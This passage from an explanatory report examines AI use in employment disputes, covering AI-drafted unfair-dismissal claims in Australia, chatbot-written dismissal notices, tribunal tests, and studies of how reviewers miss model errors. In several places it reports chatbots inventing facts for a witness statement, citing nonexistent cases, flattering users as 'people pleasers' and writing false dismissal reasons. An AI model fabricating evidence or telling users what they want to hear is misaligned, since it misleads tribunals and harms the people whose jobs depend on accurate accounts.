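### Justice Hatcher's ten minutes

Australia has better evidence, because its tribunal asked the applicants. The Fair Work Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, also tested ChatGPT himself. In a February 2026 speech, he described telling it that he had been dismissed and giving it a few basic facts. According to Dynamic Business' *AI-written Fair Work claims are surging. Small businesses are paying the price*, in less than ten minutes it produced an application ready to file and a witness statement containing "a substantially-invented story" about the dismissal, and suggested he could expect between $15,000 and $40,000.

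One test by one judge can't show how often this happens, and a real applicant might have corrected the story before filing it. The model made up details because a witness statement needs them and Hatcher hadn't supplied any. Pryce would run the same risk if she gave a model six lines of rough notes and asked it to write Calder's statement. The Commission's guidance now says that AI must not create the factual content of a witness statement, for either side.

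The usual estimate, that 40 to 50 per cent of applicants use AI, comes from the Commission's early research, which officials described to a Senate committee in June. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of the applicants surveyed said they had used AI, employers suspected that the share was higher, and Commission members put it nearer to half. Only the lower figure comes from applicants, who know whether they used AI, though some may not have wanted to admit it.

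The full research, by the consultancy Pivot, included 18 interviews and surveys of 408 applicants and 211 respondents, the latter mostly from the employers' side. HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* reports that about 77 per cent of the applicants who used AI chose ChatGPT, and around 60 per cent relied on a free version. Pivot placed users on a spectrum, from people who check the output and ask the tool to argue against their own case to people who accept a fluent answer at face value. Those who accepted answers at face value were more likely to bring weak claims and expect too much money. Between October 2025 and March 2026, members of the Commission noticed signs of AI, from one party or both, in half to three-quarters of their cases. They were judging by the look of the documents, so that range is less certain than the survey result.

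Hatcher says "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the principal cause of the growth in the Commission's work. Applications ran at a little over 30,000 a year until about 2023, reached 44,075 in 2024–25, and were heading for between 50,000 and 55,000 in 2025–26. He points out that dismissal claims used to rise and fall with redundancies, but stopped doing so at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

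The Commission's figures allow a rough check of how much of the rise AI could explain. An annual total of 52,000 would be about 21,000 more than before. If 40 per cent of applicants used AI, that is also about 21,000 people. AI could therefore explain the whole rise only if hardly any of them would have applied without it, which seems unlikely. It could explain just over half if roughly half of them would not have applied otherwise, which is possible. This estimate is only a guide, because the survey covered individual disputes and the totals include other kinds of case. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out the effects of other changes in the same years.

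Some of the people who would not have filed without AI have genuine claims. Wolters Kluwer (2026) lists the administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers that used to make some applicants give up before filing. Someone with a good case and poor written English faced all of them. Hatcher accepts that a tool that explains the process in plain language helps a person with a genuine claim, even though, as Information Age reports, it can also lend a "sheen of legal plausibility" to a bad one.

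Results have varied for workers who use AI to bring claims. Gregory Baker, a computing academic, represented himself against Macquarie University in August 2026 and won the right to ongoing part-time employment. He credited AI agents that he had trained, according to Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case*. In a case reported the same month, a former Aldi worker who had relied on AI for a hopeless dismissal claim had to pay $1,230 towards the company's costs. Baker knows far more about the technology than most applicants. A fair comparison would measure how often claims succeed among all those that disclose AI and all those that don't, which the new forms should make possible.

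### Getting back to what happened

A British employer can't use any of this as a reason to ignore Fisk. Elaine Huttley, who heads employment law at Irwin Mitchell, calls AI "a people pleaser" that exaggerates how badly the employer has behaved. But she tells employers not to dismiss a concern because they dislike its tone or suspect the employee used AI. She thinks the best way to understand a thirty-page grievance is to meet the person who sent it.

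Owen John's advice in Wales HR Network is similar on the main point, although he begins with how to spot AI writing. He lists length, repetition, many headings and American spelling as signs, and suggests using an online detector, but warns about pasting personal data into it. The detector seems unlikely to help Pryce, because a positive result wouldn't make the allegation false and she would have to investigate it anyway. His suggestion of an early meeting is more useful, because it lets her separate Fisk's own concerns from anything the chatbot added.

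Suppose the complaint says Tully "engaged in a sustained campaign of intimidation". At the meeting, Fisk says she never felt intimidated, only embarrassed and then angry about the work. Pryce should record the correction and drop the phrase, but she shouldn't treat it as a lie, since Fisk may have accepted the wording because it sounded official. Pryce should be more careful with a factual detail that Fisk doesn't recognise, such as a second incident in October, and ask where it came from. Tully is entitled to know that Fisk has withdrawn it.

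The worst response to nine pages of AI prose would be to have another model summarise them and start from the summary. The first model may have added an incident in October and the second may leave out the lost work, and Pryce would then interview Tully about a complaint that Fisk never made. Under the Commission's guidance, a party can't use one AI tool to verify another's output, according to Hall and Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims*. Talking to Fisk for an hour before anyone settles the scope of the investigation would be more useful.

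## Dismissal letters and reasons written with a chatbot

An employer can investigate a case carefully and still make a mistake in the dismissal message. In two Australian cases, a boss used ChatGPT to write that message, and the employer later told the Fair Work Commission that the message didn't mean what it appeared to mean. The Commission held both employers to the words they had sent. Both would probably have lost even without a chatbot, because they made their worst mistakes before drafting the message.

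### "Abandonment" after two days' sickness

Daniel O'Hurley was a legal assistant at Cornerstone Legal, a Perth law firm. On 6 and 7 March 2024 he had a migraine, and each morning he texted one of the firm's directors to say he couldn't come in. *ChatGPT at centre of unfair dismissal case*, an article from the Western Australian business association CCIWA, reports that he had used up his sick leave and so asked to take the second day as annual leave. He had medical certificates for both days.

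Another director, Tim Houweling, knew about the request for annual leave but not about the migraine. He already thought O'Hurley was unreliable, and used ChatGPT to write a text message to O'Hurley headed "Notice of Employment Termination Due to Abandonment". The message said the firm would pay out his leave and arrange for him to return his office key. Neilson (2024), in *Legal assistant says he was fired in ChatGPT text message*, reports that the two men met the next day and that the firm offered O'Hurley a promotion.

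The text message was wrong to cite O'Hurley's request for leave as evidence of abandonment. HRD's *Internal miscommunication leads to alleged 'abandonment of employment'* quotes the Commission's definition, which covers someone who stops coming to work "without proper excuse or explanation" and so shows that they are unwilling or unable to do the job. A person who asks for a day off usually intends to come back.

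Cornerstone argued that the message had not ended O'Hurley's employment, pointing out that he had later come to the office for a meeting, sent in more medical certificates and asked for an advance on his wages. Commissioner Paul Schneider decided that the message plainly ended the job, and that Houweling couldn't take it back without O'Hurley's agreement. This ruling on jurisdiction allowed O'Hurley to continue with a "general protections" claim, which alleges that an employer acted for a prohibited reason. Schneider did not decide whether Cornerstone had done so or whether the dismissal was fair.

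The business writer Toten blames the episode mainly on poor communication between the two directors, and he is surely right, since Houweling would have learned about the migraine from one phone call. Employers also make this mistake when there is no sign that they used a chatbot. HRD's *Employer treats interstate move as resignation* describes a 2026 case in which an Australian employer treated a worker on certified medical leave as having abandoned her job, and the Commission again found that the employer had dismissed her.

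It isn't clear whether the word "abandonment" came from Houweling or ChatGPT, but ChatGPT probably made the message more formal. An angry man typing on his phone might have written "don't bother coming back", and the firm could have argued that he was only venting. That argument is much harder to make about a notice with a heading and arrangements for final pay.

A casual message wouldn't necessarily have protected the firm, though. The Workplace Relations Commission's *Adjudication Officer Recommendation on dispute under Industrial Relations Act 1969* describes the case of an Irish café's head chef, who said she wasn't allowed to work while she renewed her immigration permission. The café told her on WhatsApp that she could "come back in a heartbeat", but also that it was taking her off its books and would advertise for a new chef. In January 2026, the adjudicator decided that this was a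 dismissal and that it was unfair, because the café had "jumped the gun" without meeting her or checking her status. He recommended €3,000 in compensation.

### The owner who blamed ChatGPT's wording

Hayley Lord had supervised housekeeping at a serviced apartment complex in Geelong, near Melbourne, for nearly five years when the owner, Mr Wu, sent her an email written with ChatGPT on 26 May 2025. *Dismissed by ChatGPT*, an article by the Australian law firm CGLaw, quotes the main parts. The email began, "we have made the difficult decision to remove the Housekeeping Supervisor position". Mr Wu then offered to discuss other roles "before any final steps are taken", but said the removal would otherwise go ahead "as planned".

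An Australian employer can defeat an unfair dismissal claim by showing that the redundancy was genuine. McCullough Robertson's *AI & ERS* (2025) explains that the employer must no longer need the job, must have consulted the employee if an industry award requires it, and must have had no reasonable way to redeploy the employee. Wu had a real business reason, since new hotels had taken customers and he and others could absorb Lord's work. But the hospitality award required consultation, which has to happen before the decision is final.

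Wu told the Commission that English wasn't his first language and that ChatGPT might not have captured his true meaning. According to HRD's *Owner used ChatGPT to draft redundancy notice and blamed language barrier*, Commissioner Redford rejected this explanation because Wu had repeatedly confirmed the decision in later emails and in his evidence. Two days after the first email, he wrote to Lord that he had the right to remove a role the business no longer needed. He also conceded that consulting her could only have given her more time to find other work.

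The excuse could be stronger in another case. Someone writing in a second language may well miss the difference between "we have decided" and "we are considering", and his later emails would have supported him if they had treated the question as open. An owner who asks a current model what to do before asking it for the letter might also get a warning that he has to consult first.

Redford was just as critical of what Wu did that day, because Wu and Lord were both at work and he could have spoken to her. Wu's company said it had put everything in writing to have clear evidence of each step, but the email became evidence for Lord's case. Redford found the dismissal unfair and awarded Lord one week's pay, $1,162 before tax, plus superannuation, because a proper consultation would have taken about a week. He also thought Lord's own accusations had contributed to the breakdown of talks about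 other work.

A British company made the same mistake without using a chatbot to draft the notice. In *Miss E Kolaniak vs Nice Systems UK Ltd*, which the Employment Tribunal decided in 2026, an American personnel director had emailed a British colleague about the employee, writing "we will need to release Ewa" about three weeks before anyone told her that her job was at risk. A later email said the company had to do it "with urgency". The judge concluded from these emails and the early removal of some of her work that the consultation was a sham.

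Chatbots can introduce mistakes, especially about the law. In HRD's *Employers warned against using AI in disputes*, a New Zealand lawyer says he has seen AI-written correspondence that misstates legal tests or cites cases that don't exist. An invented precedent in a dismissal letter would embarrass the employer, but it wouldn't necessarily make the dismissal unfair if a manager had decided the case properly beforehand, because a tribunal would care more about how the manager reached the decision.

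### The Burchell test, step by step

As far as the law firm Howard Kennedy knew when it wrote *AI in employment procedures*, British employment tribunals had not yet formally considered a case in which a manager relied on AI to make a disciplinary decision. Morgan, Doherty and Healy wrote in *Ireland* in September 2026 that Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission hadn't directly considered the question either. Lawyers are therefore predicting how tribunals will apply tests that judges developed for human decisions.

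In Britain the main test is the Burchell test, from a 1978 case about an employee of British Home Stores. A tribunal asks whether the employer believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and had investigated as much as was reasonable by the time it formed the belief. The tribunal does not decide for itself whether the employee was guilty. If the employer meets all three conditions, the tribunal then asks whether dismissal was within the range of penalties a reasonable employer might have chosen.

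Suppose the manager chairing Ruth Calder's hearing uploads the investigation report to a chatbot and asks, "Is gross misconduct proved?" The reply is yes, with five reasons. The chair agrees, and the insurer dismisses Calder.

**Genuine belief.** Rhodes and Hornsey warn that the tribunal may doubt whether the chair held a belief of their own. That could happen, especially if the chair can't explain any of the five reasons. But tribunals can be forgiving on this point. In *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc* (2025), the Employment Tribunal accepted that the manager who dismissed a call-centre worker and the one who heard his appeal both genuinely believed he was guilty of some misconduct, even though neither could say clearly what the charges had been. A chair who was sincerely persuaded by what the chatbot wrote could truthfully say so.

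The insurer is more likely to lose on whether it had reasonable grounds, as BT did. BT's case shows how easily a decision-maker can miss one line of evidence. Jack Caird had posted a screenshot about Islamophobia Awareness Month in a work chat. He remarked that it lasted a full month, then added, "cos thats what this nation needs right now". He told the two managers he was objecting to the length. Both rejected that explanation, and neither took account of his message about the full month, which supported it.

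A model's summary could easily leave out a short message like that, though nothing in the judgment suggests that AI caused this oversight. In Calder's case, the missing line might be the witness's comment that the whole team skipped the second signature. If the chair read only the summary, their belief might be sincere, but they would struggle to show reasonable grounds for it.

BT also relied on conduct it had never charged Caird with. Both managers held it against him that he hadn't reported colleagues' offensive jokes, some of them in a separate chat about his trip to Poland. The manager who dismissed him admitted that the outcome might have been different without this failure to report. The tribunal cited a Court of Appeal ruling that an employer should normally dismiss an employee only for what it has charged them with.

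A chatbot could cause the same problem if the chair gave it the whole file and asked for a strong dismissal letter. It might add that Calder was late with a report in April and that Innes didn't consider her a team player. The letter would look more convincing, but it would be harder to defend because neither point was in Calder's invitation to the hearing, so she would have had no reason to prepare an answer.

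Asking a chatbot for "the reasons for dismissal" could also produce a letter that leaves out any allegation the chair rejected. BT's manager left one out without using a chatbot. He accepted that when Caird called a colleague an "Arab", the word was a local nickname for a Dundee United supporter, so he dropped the charge and didn't mention it in his written reasons. The manager who heard the appeal then revived the charge and used it to uphold the dismissal.

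BT's appeal manager used Microsoft's Copilot to turn a transcript of the appeal meeting into summary notes, and the tribunal received those notes instead of the transcript. The tribunal didn't criticise this. It awarded Caird £10,926.46 because of what the managers had done. The judgment doesn't bind other tribunals or give employers general permission to rely on such notes, but it suggests that using AI for clerical work need not damage a case.

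A chatbot can't make up for the lack of a reasonable investigation. At her hearing, Calder might say that the whole team skipped the second signature. A reasonable chair would then ask for her colleagues' payment records. If the chair asked the chatbot instead, it might answer that her claim was "unsupported by the evidence", which would be true only because nobody had checked those records.

A better letter would not have fixed the flaws in the dismissal in *Ms R Oakley v Business Computer Projects Ltd* (Employment Tribunal, 2025). A software company dismissed a technical author after a loss of data. The managing director investigated the loss, recommended disciplinary action and then decided the case himself. He accepted that a colleague's work on the technical author's computer had probably caused the loss, yet the colleague received only a written warning. The company blamed the technical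 author for failing to make backups, although she had been making them with the equipment it gave her.

The tribunal found that he hadn't investigated properly. It also criticised the dismissal letter for not explaining the findings, which made it harder for her to appeal. A chatbot could have written two pages of explanation in seconds. That explanation might have helped her see what to challenge, but the dismissal would still have been unfair.

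Howard Kennedy also objects that the employee has no say in the prompt, although different wording could produce a very different answer. Calder could have challenged a witness's account at her hearing, but not a question that the chair typed in private. This would be a problem even if the chair had read every page of the file.

A chair who had read the file and reached a provisional view could instead ask the model for the best argument that Calder was innocent. That seems less risky, since it might expose a gap in the evidence and the chair would still judge the argument. Rhodes and Hornsey would object, because they want managers to use AI only after they have decided. Their rule is easier to follow, and compliance is easier to prove, but it rules out a check that might help the employee.

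### A hearing script that someone else wrote

The Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) suggests a tribunal may tolerate more outside help than Rhodes and Hornsey's comparison with meddling personnel staff implies. Unlike Caird's case, it is an appeal decision, so British employment tribunals have to follow it.

The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, dismissed Mr Alom in 2021 after deciding that he had sent a colleague an anonymous, threatening email. A member of its personnel team had written a script for the manager who chaired his hearing. Most of the script set out the order of the hearing, but it also included lines for the manager calling the message "one of the most unpleasant emails I've read" and telling Alom that his reply to an earlier question was "evasive". The dismissal letter also used the word "evasive". Alom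 argued that the manager had made up his mind in advance.

Judge Auerbach thought this argument had some merit. He thought parts of the script were inappropriate because they suggested what view the manager should give. But he decided the original tribunal had been entitled to believe the manager, who had answered questions about his decision at the hearing. The script included a request for Alom's side of the story and didn't assume an outcome, and the dismissal letter set out the manager's own reasoning.

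So a script from someone else, even a slanted one, doesn't automatically make a dismissal unfair, and the same should be true if a model writes it. A list of neutral questions from ChatGPT would probably do little harm if the chair listened to the answers and could explain the decision. But scripts are still risky after Alom's case, because the appeal judge asked only whether the original tribunal was entitled to reach its conclusion. Another tribunal could see a similar script and disbelieve the manager.

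Using a chatbot instead of a personnel officer could also hurt the employer's case. An officer can tell the tribunal what she meant by a phrase and what the manager asked her for. With a chatbot, the tribunal would have only the manager's account and any prompts the employer had to disclose. If the chair had typed "write a script for the meeting where we dismiss Ruth Calder" two days before the hearing, it would look as if the chair had already decided to dismiss her. The emails about "releasing" an employee damaged Nice Systems' case in a similar way.

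The chair's choice of files also matters. Alom complained that he had never seen transcripts of the interviews with his colleague. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this wasn't unfair, partly because the manager hadn't seen or relied on them either. Irwin Mitchell's *Is a dismissal likely to be unfair* (2025) notes that the position might have been different if the manager had. If Calder's chair uploaded the whole investigation folder and asked for a script, the questions could draw on interviews that she had never read. The chair might not realise where the questions came from.

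Irwin Mitchell thinks it is fine to script the opening and closing of a hearing, but advises against scripting the whole exchange. An inexperienced manager may not want to depart from the script and may miss an obvious follow-up question. Managers also have to explain their decisions in their own words, sometimes years later. The tribunal heard Alom's case more than two years after his dismissal, and Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* reports that open claims grew by a further 55 per cent in 2025/26.

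Morgan and colleagues describe an Irish case that shows the same difficulty from the employee's side. A worker who had relied on AI to bring a claim against a car wash business couldn't clearly explain its basis, which weakened the case. A manager who let a chatbot do the reasoning could struggle just as much under questioning.

### When the written reason changes: pretext in the United States

Most private employers in the United States don't have to pass an equivalent of the Burchell test. An at-will employer can dismiss someone for a poor reason as long as it is lawful, so the legal argument is often about whether the reason the employer gave was the real one. A false reason that hides an unlawful one is called a pretext.

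Courts often analyze discrimination claims in three steps, which come from a 1973 Supreme Court case, McDonnell Douglas v. Green. The employee first shows facts that make discrimination plausible, such as that she was qualified for a job the employer then gave to someone much younger. The employer must then state a lawful reason for its decision. If it does, the employee can try to show that this reason is a pretext. Evidence that the employer's explanation has changed can help her do that, and it may determine whether her case reaches a jury.

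In an invented example, Dana Whitlock, a 58-year-old insurance adjuster in Ohio, complains in January that her manager gives all the training places to younger staff. In March the company tells the manager to cut one post. He emails the personnel department to say he has chosen Whitlock because her territory has the fewest claims, and the department records the reason as "position eliminated".

He then asks a chatbot for "a professional termination letter that will hold up in court". He gives her name and job title and adds that she "hasn't really been keeping up", but he doesn't attach his email. The chatbot writes a letter dismissing her for "sustained performance deficiencies despite repeated coaching", and he signs it.

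Whitlock's lawyer now has an email about claim numbers, a form that says the company eliminated the post, and a letter about poor performance. Her last three reviews all say "meets expectations", and there is no record of coaching. The lawyer would argue that the company changed its story because it was hiding the real reason, her age or her complaint.

The manager's original explanation may have been true. If so, the job cut was defensible, but the letter the chatbot wrote gives a false reason for it. He could tell the jury that he used a chatbot and didn't read the letter properly, and some jurors might believe him. But he would be admitting that he signed an untrue account of why she lost her job.

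In two later decisions, the Supreme Court said that a jury may infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation but doesn't have to. Many courts also ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, even if the reason was mistaken. That could help the manager if he sincerely thought Whitlock was slow, but not with the "repeated coaching", because he knows whether he coached her.

A difference between two documents isn't always suspicious. If the March email had said that Whitlock had the fewest claims and also the lowest accuracy score, a letter explaining both points would only add detail. A letter is a problem when it replaces or contradicts the earlier reason. A model without access to the earlier record can't check whether its draft does this.

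Most states don't require a private employer to give a reason in a dismissal letter. The company needed only two sentences to tell her that it was eliminating her position and when. Those sentences would also have matched what the manager wrote in March.

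## Whether human review catches a model's mistakes

Whitlock's manager signed a letter he hadn't read properly. JPMorgan, Citi and most of the lawyers quoted earlier accept AI drafting if a person checks the text. Apart from the managers who say they let AI decide alone, most employers probably do have someone check, but this protects an employee only if the reviewer notices the mistakes.

In several experiments in hiring, medicine and academic writing, reviewers missed more than half of a model's mistakes. This section relies on those fields because published studies of managers editing AI-drafted feedback are hard to find.

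### Going along with a recommendation

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, links it to a preference for mental shortcuts. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Innes would face the same temptation to leave a mistake uncorrected, since he can approve a paragraph about Calder with one click but would have to search his emails to correct it.

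In the experiment closest to personnel work, a hiring study called *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States shortlist applicants for 16 jobs. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five résumés. Two applicants were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included so that the researchers could discard careless answers. Participants chose once without help and three times with recommendations presented as coming from an AI. The researchers had made these recommendations neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

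Anyone who picked three of the four qualified applicants had to favour one group. The table shows how often they favoured the white applicants for the eight better-paid jobs.

| AI's recommendations | AI favoured white applicants | Participants favoured white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
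| Severely biased towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. In some conditions, even those who thought the recommendations were poor moved towards them, and hiring experience made no detectable difference. The University of Washington (2025) reported that bias dropped 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations. But none of the pairwise comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so employers shouldn't count on such a test to reduce bias.

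These results come from hiring, and applying them to discipline is an extrapolation. The qualified applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. The chair of Calder's hearing would have evidence favoring one outcome, more than four minutes to read it, and a possible appeal to consider, which should make the chair harder to sway than the participants were. Innes might be easier to sway than a stranger if the software's output happened to match his view.

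A first draft can also act as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little. If Innes reads a draft that suggests a rating of two before he has thought about Calder's year, he may only ask whether a two is fair. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and inexperienced ones' from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the percentages won't carry over to a real product. Still, a personnel tool that gets its first ten summaries right could make a manager check later ones less carefully.

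### Editing against the clock

A tired manager can skip any of the many small decisions involved in editing a letter. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors.

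Human review can work much better than that. According to *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. People correcting a dictated note can often compare it with a recording or their own memory. Fisk would be in a similar position if she corrected the transcript of her own interview, but the manager deciding her case wouldn't be, because he wasn't at the interview.

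Careful editing also uses up the time that the tool was supposed to save. Researchers who analyzed 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A manager short of time who finds the same with performance reviews can go back to writing them without the tool or edit its drafts less carefully.

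Fluent prose may make reviewers more likely to miss a model's mistakes. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones when they didn't know the source. The AI's abstracts may have needed less work, but a manager could easily assume that a well-written paragraph is accurate.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a mathematical account of how much checking is worthwhile. Under his assumptions, a worker should check a draft only if the model's error rate is above this threshold:

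threshold = time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it in the draft)

If finding an error takes five minutes on average, missing it wastes 600 minutes and fixing it takes ten, the threshold error rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85 per cent. While the model's error rate is above this threshold, a worker who knows the true rate checks less as the model improves, so the work gets faster but errors still get through at 0.85 per cent. A better model improves accuracy only once its error rate drops below the threshold. Making errors quicker to find lowers the threshold, so fewer get through.

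A worker who trusts the model too much finishes sooner and lets more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking figures in business briefs. When he gave it an error rate for the drafts that was one-tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. The experiment doesn't measure how people behave, but an employer that records only the time saved would rate a manager who checks carelessly above one who checks thoroughly.

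Requiring reviewers to give reasons seems to help them catch mistakes. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised comparison of 129 students, who were given eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to click accept or reject accepted 65 per cent of the flawed suggestions. Those who also had to write a reason accepted 41 per cent, and were no less likely to accept the good ones. That is a useful improvement, but they still accepted many flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial. Someone checking an AI-written account at work could likewise type "matches my recollection" beside every sentence.

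### False statements and missing ones

A reviewer can check a false statement against the records. If Calder's dismissal letter wrongly lists four payments, the chair can open the payment records and find only three. But if a summary leaves out the witness's comment that the whole team skipped the second signature, nothing in the summary will prompt the chair to look for it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI in legal work, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. On that argument, rereading the summary would not help the chair find the comment.

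The evidence on human reviewers is a little more encouraging. The doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as false statements, though they missed most of both. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found 50.4 per cent of omissions when they had the source document beside them, and consider that figure optimistic. But a patient's message may be only a few lines long, while Calder's chair would have forty pages of interviews to compare. The investigator who conducted those interviews has a better chance of noticing an omission.

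### An invented calculation

Small error rates add up over a long document. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's summary of the case against Calder has 50 statements, each with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 64 per cent.

Suppose a reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors. Each statement then has a 0.6 per cent chance of containing an error that the reviewer misses (0.02 × 0.30), and the chance that at least one error survives across 50 statements is 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or about 26 per cent. Only the reviewing differs in the other rows below. All the catch rates are invented, though one-third is close to the rate Biro's doctors achieved.

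| Review | Chance that at least one error survives |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| One reader who catches a third of errors | 49% |
| One reader who catches 70% | 26% |
| The same reader, if source links raise the rate to 85% | 14% |
| The same reader, if source links lower the rate to 50% | 39% |
| A second reader who catches 70% of what the first missed | 9% |
| A second reader who catches 30% of what the first missed | 19% |

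Links to sources might make reviewers catch fewer of a model's mistakes, because a citation can reassure people who should be suspicious. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. When the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

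Those numbers are small, and the doctors judged whether a source was supportive, so the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty. But a tool like SpeakUp's, which cites a source for each finding, could pose the same danger. The chair might click on "Calder knew the rule", see a real interview in which a witness mentions the rule, and move on without noticing that the witness was describing a training session Calder had missed.

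A second reader helps most if they notice different things from the first. Two managers from the same department may both accept a plausible mistake, and the second may check less carefully if they know the first has already checked. The last row of the table therefore assumes a catch rate of only 30 per cent.

The errors may also not be independent. If the transcript attributes the union representative's words to Fisk, several statements in the summary could be wrong for the same reason and seem to corroborate one another. The calculation also covers only the 50 statements in the summary, so a summary that left out the most important witness could still score as perfect.

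### Asking a model to check the text

An employer could use another model as the second reader. It costs little and won't get tired by the twentieth letter. The best tests of this approach come from academic reviewing, where researchers can plant errors in a paper and see whether a model finds them.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 computer science papers. Some changed a number so that it contradicted the results, and others reversed a conclusion. Two older models found 12.1 per cent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2 per cent when also told to cross-check the paper's claims. Neither model caught any reversed trends with the ordinary prompt. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway, so a model used as a checker can introduce new errors.

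Newer models catch far more errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so an employer that wants a second opinion from software should use a different model. The tests behind the 22 and 71 per cent figures used different errors as well as different models, so the gap may not be due only to better models.

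GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 each, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. A manager who gets 51 comments on a dismissal letter may well skim them.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, and none of the systems flagged the omission. Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in medicine. They gave a model the transcript of a consultation and a clinical note, and asked it to score the note. When they had added or altered something in a note, the model scored it below the correct version in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs, depending on the set-up. When they had removed a fact, it did so in only 50 to 63 per cent of pairs, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

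Telling the model to look for omissions didn't solve this, but having it list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped. A single prompt that did both steps flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the complete ones. A longer procedure caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with a missing fact, but it raised fewer false alarms and named the missing fact. Both worked less well when the note mentioned the fact again somewhere else. Fox's company sells this kind of checking and so has an interest in favourable results, but these results are modest.

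In Calder's case, a prompt such as "list everything each witness said about second signatures, then check whether the summary includes it" should therefore work better than "is anything missing?" However, somebody must already know that second signatures matter to write that prompt. A model may be a useful extra check, but the chair would still have to read the interviews.

### Errors with and without the tool

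Supporters of AI can fairly reply that managers make mistakes without it. Innes might forget the claim Calder rescued, get the date of a warning wrong, or leave out a witness he dislikes. If 30 per cent of his own summaries contain a serious error, a tool that reduces this to 26 per cent is an improvement, even if 26 per cent sounds alarming. A fair comparison would have someone audit finished documents produced with and without a model, without knowing which are which.

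In the hiring experiment, participants favoured neither group when working alone, but a biased AI made them biased. In the dermatology study, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent after they saw the AI's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the gain may have come simply from thinking about the question twice, which the study could not rule out because no group reconsidered its answers without the AI.

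The counts that Chanda and colleagues report also imply that the AI alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time, so the doctors' review made the final answers less accurate than the AI's own. This is evidence against the assumption that adding a person always makes a system safer. It is weaker evidence about dismissals, because each question had one agreed answer and textbooks covered the subject well.

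When a tool saves time but lets more errors through, Lijo suggests dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors. Suppose a summary takes six hours without the tool and two hours with it, but the share containing a serious error rises from 20 in 100 to 26 in 100. Over 100 summaries, the tool saves 400 hours and adds six errors, so it is worth using only if a serious error takes less than about 67 hours to put right, and one contested dismissal could easily take longer.

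By Lijo's reasoning, an employer that wants to stop checking a model's drafts would need to audit about 300 in a row without finding an error to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 is faulty. Few employers write 300 dismissal letters in a year. These calculations also count the employer's hours but leave out the harm to Calder, who could lose her job over a mistake.

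## Discrimination claims and the problem of proof

Unlike a manager checking a model's draft, an employee who suspects that software helped choose her for dismissal usually can't see the underlying records. In the United States, she often can't take the question to open court either. Employees who sued Meta in July 2026 faced both problems. Their claims are unproved and mostly concern scores computed from activity data, with generated text playing a minor part.

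### Twenty-six employees against Meta

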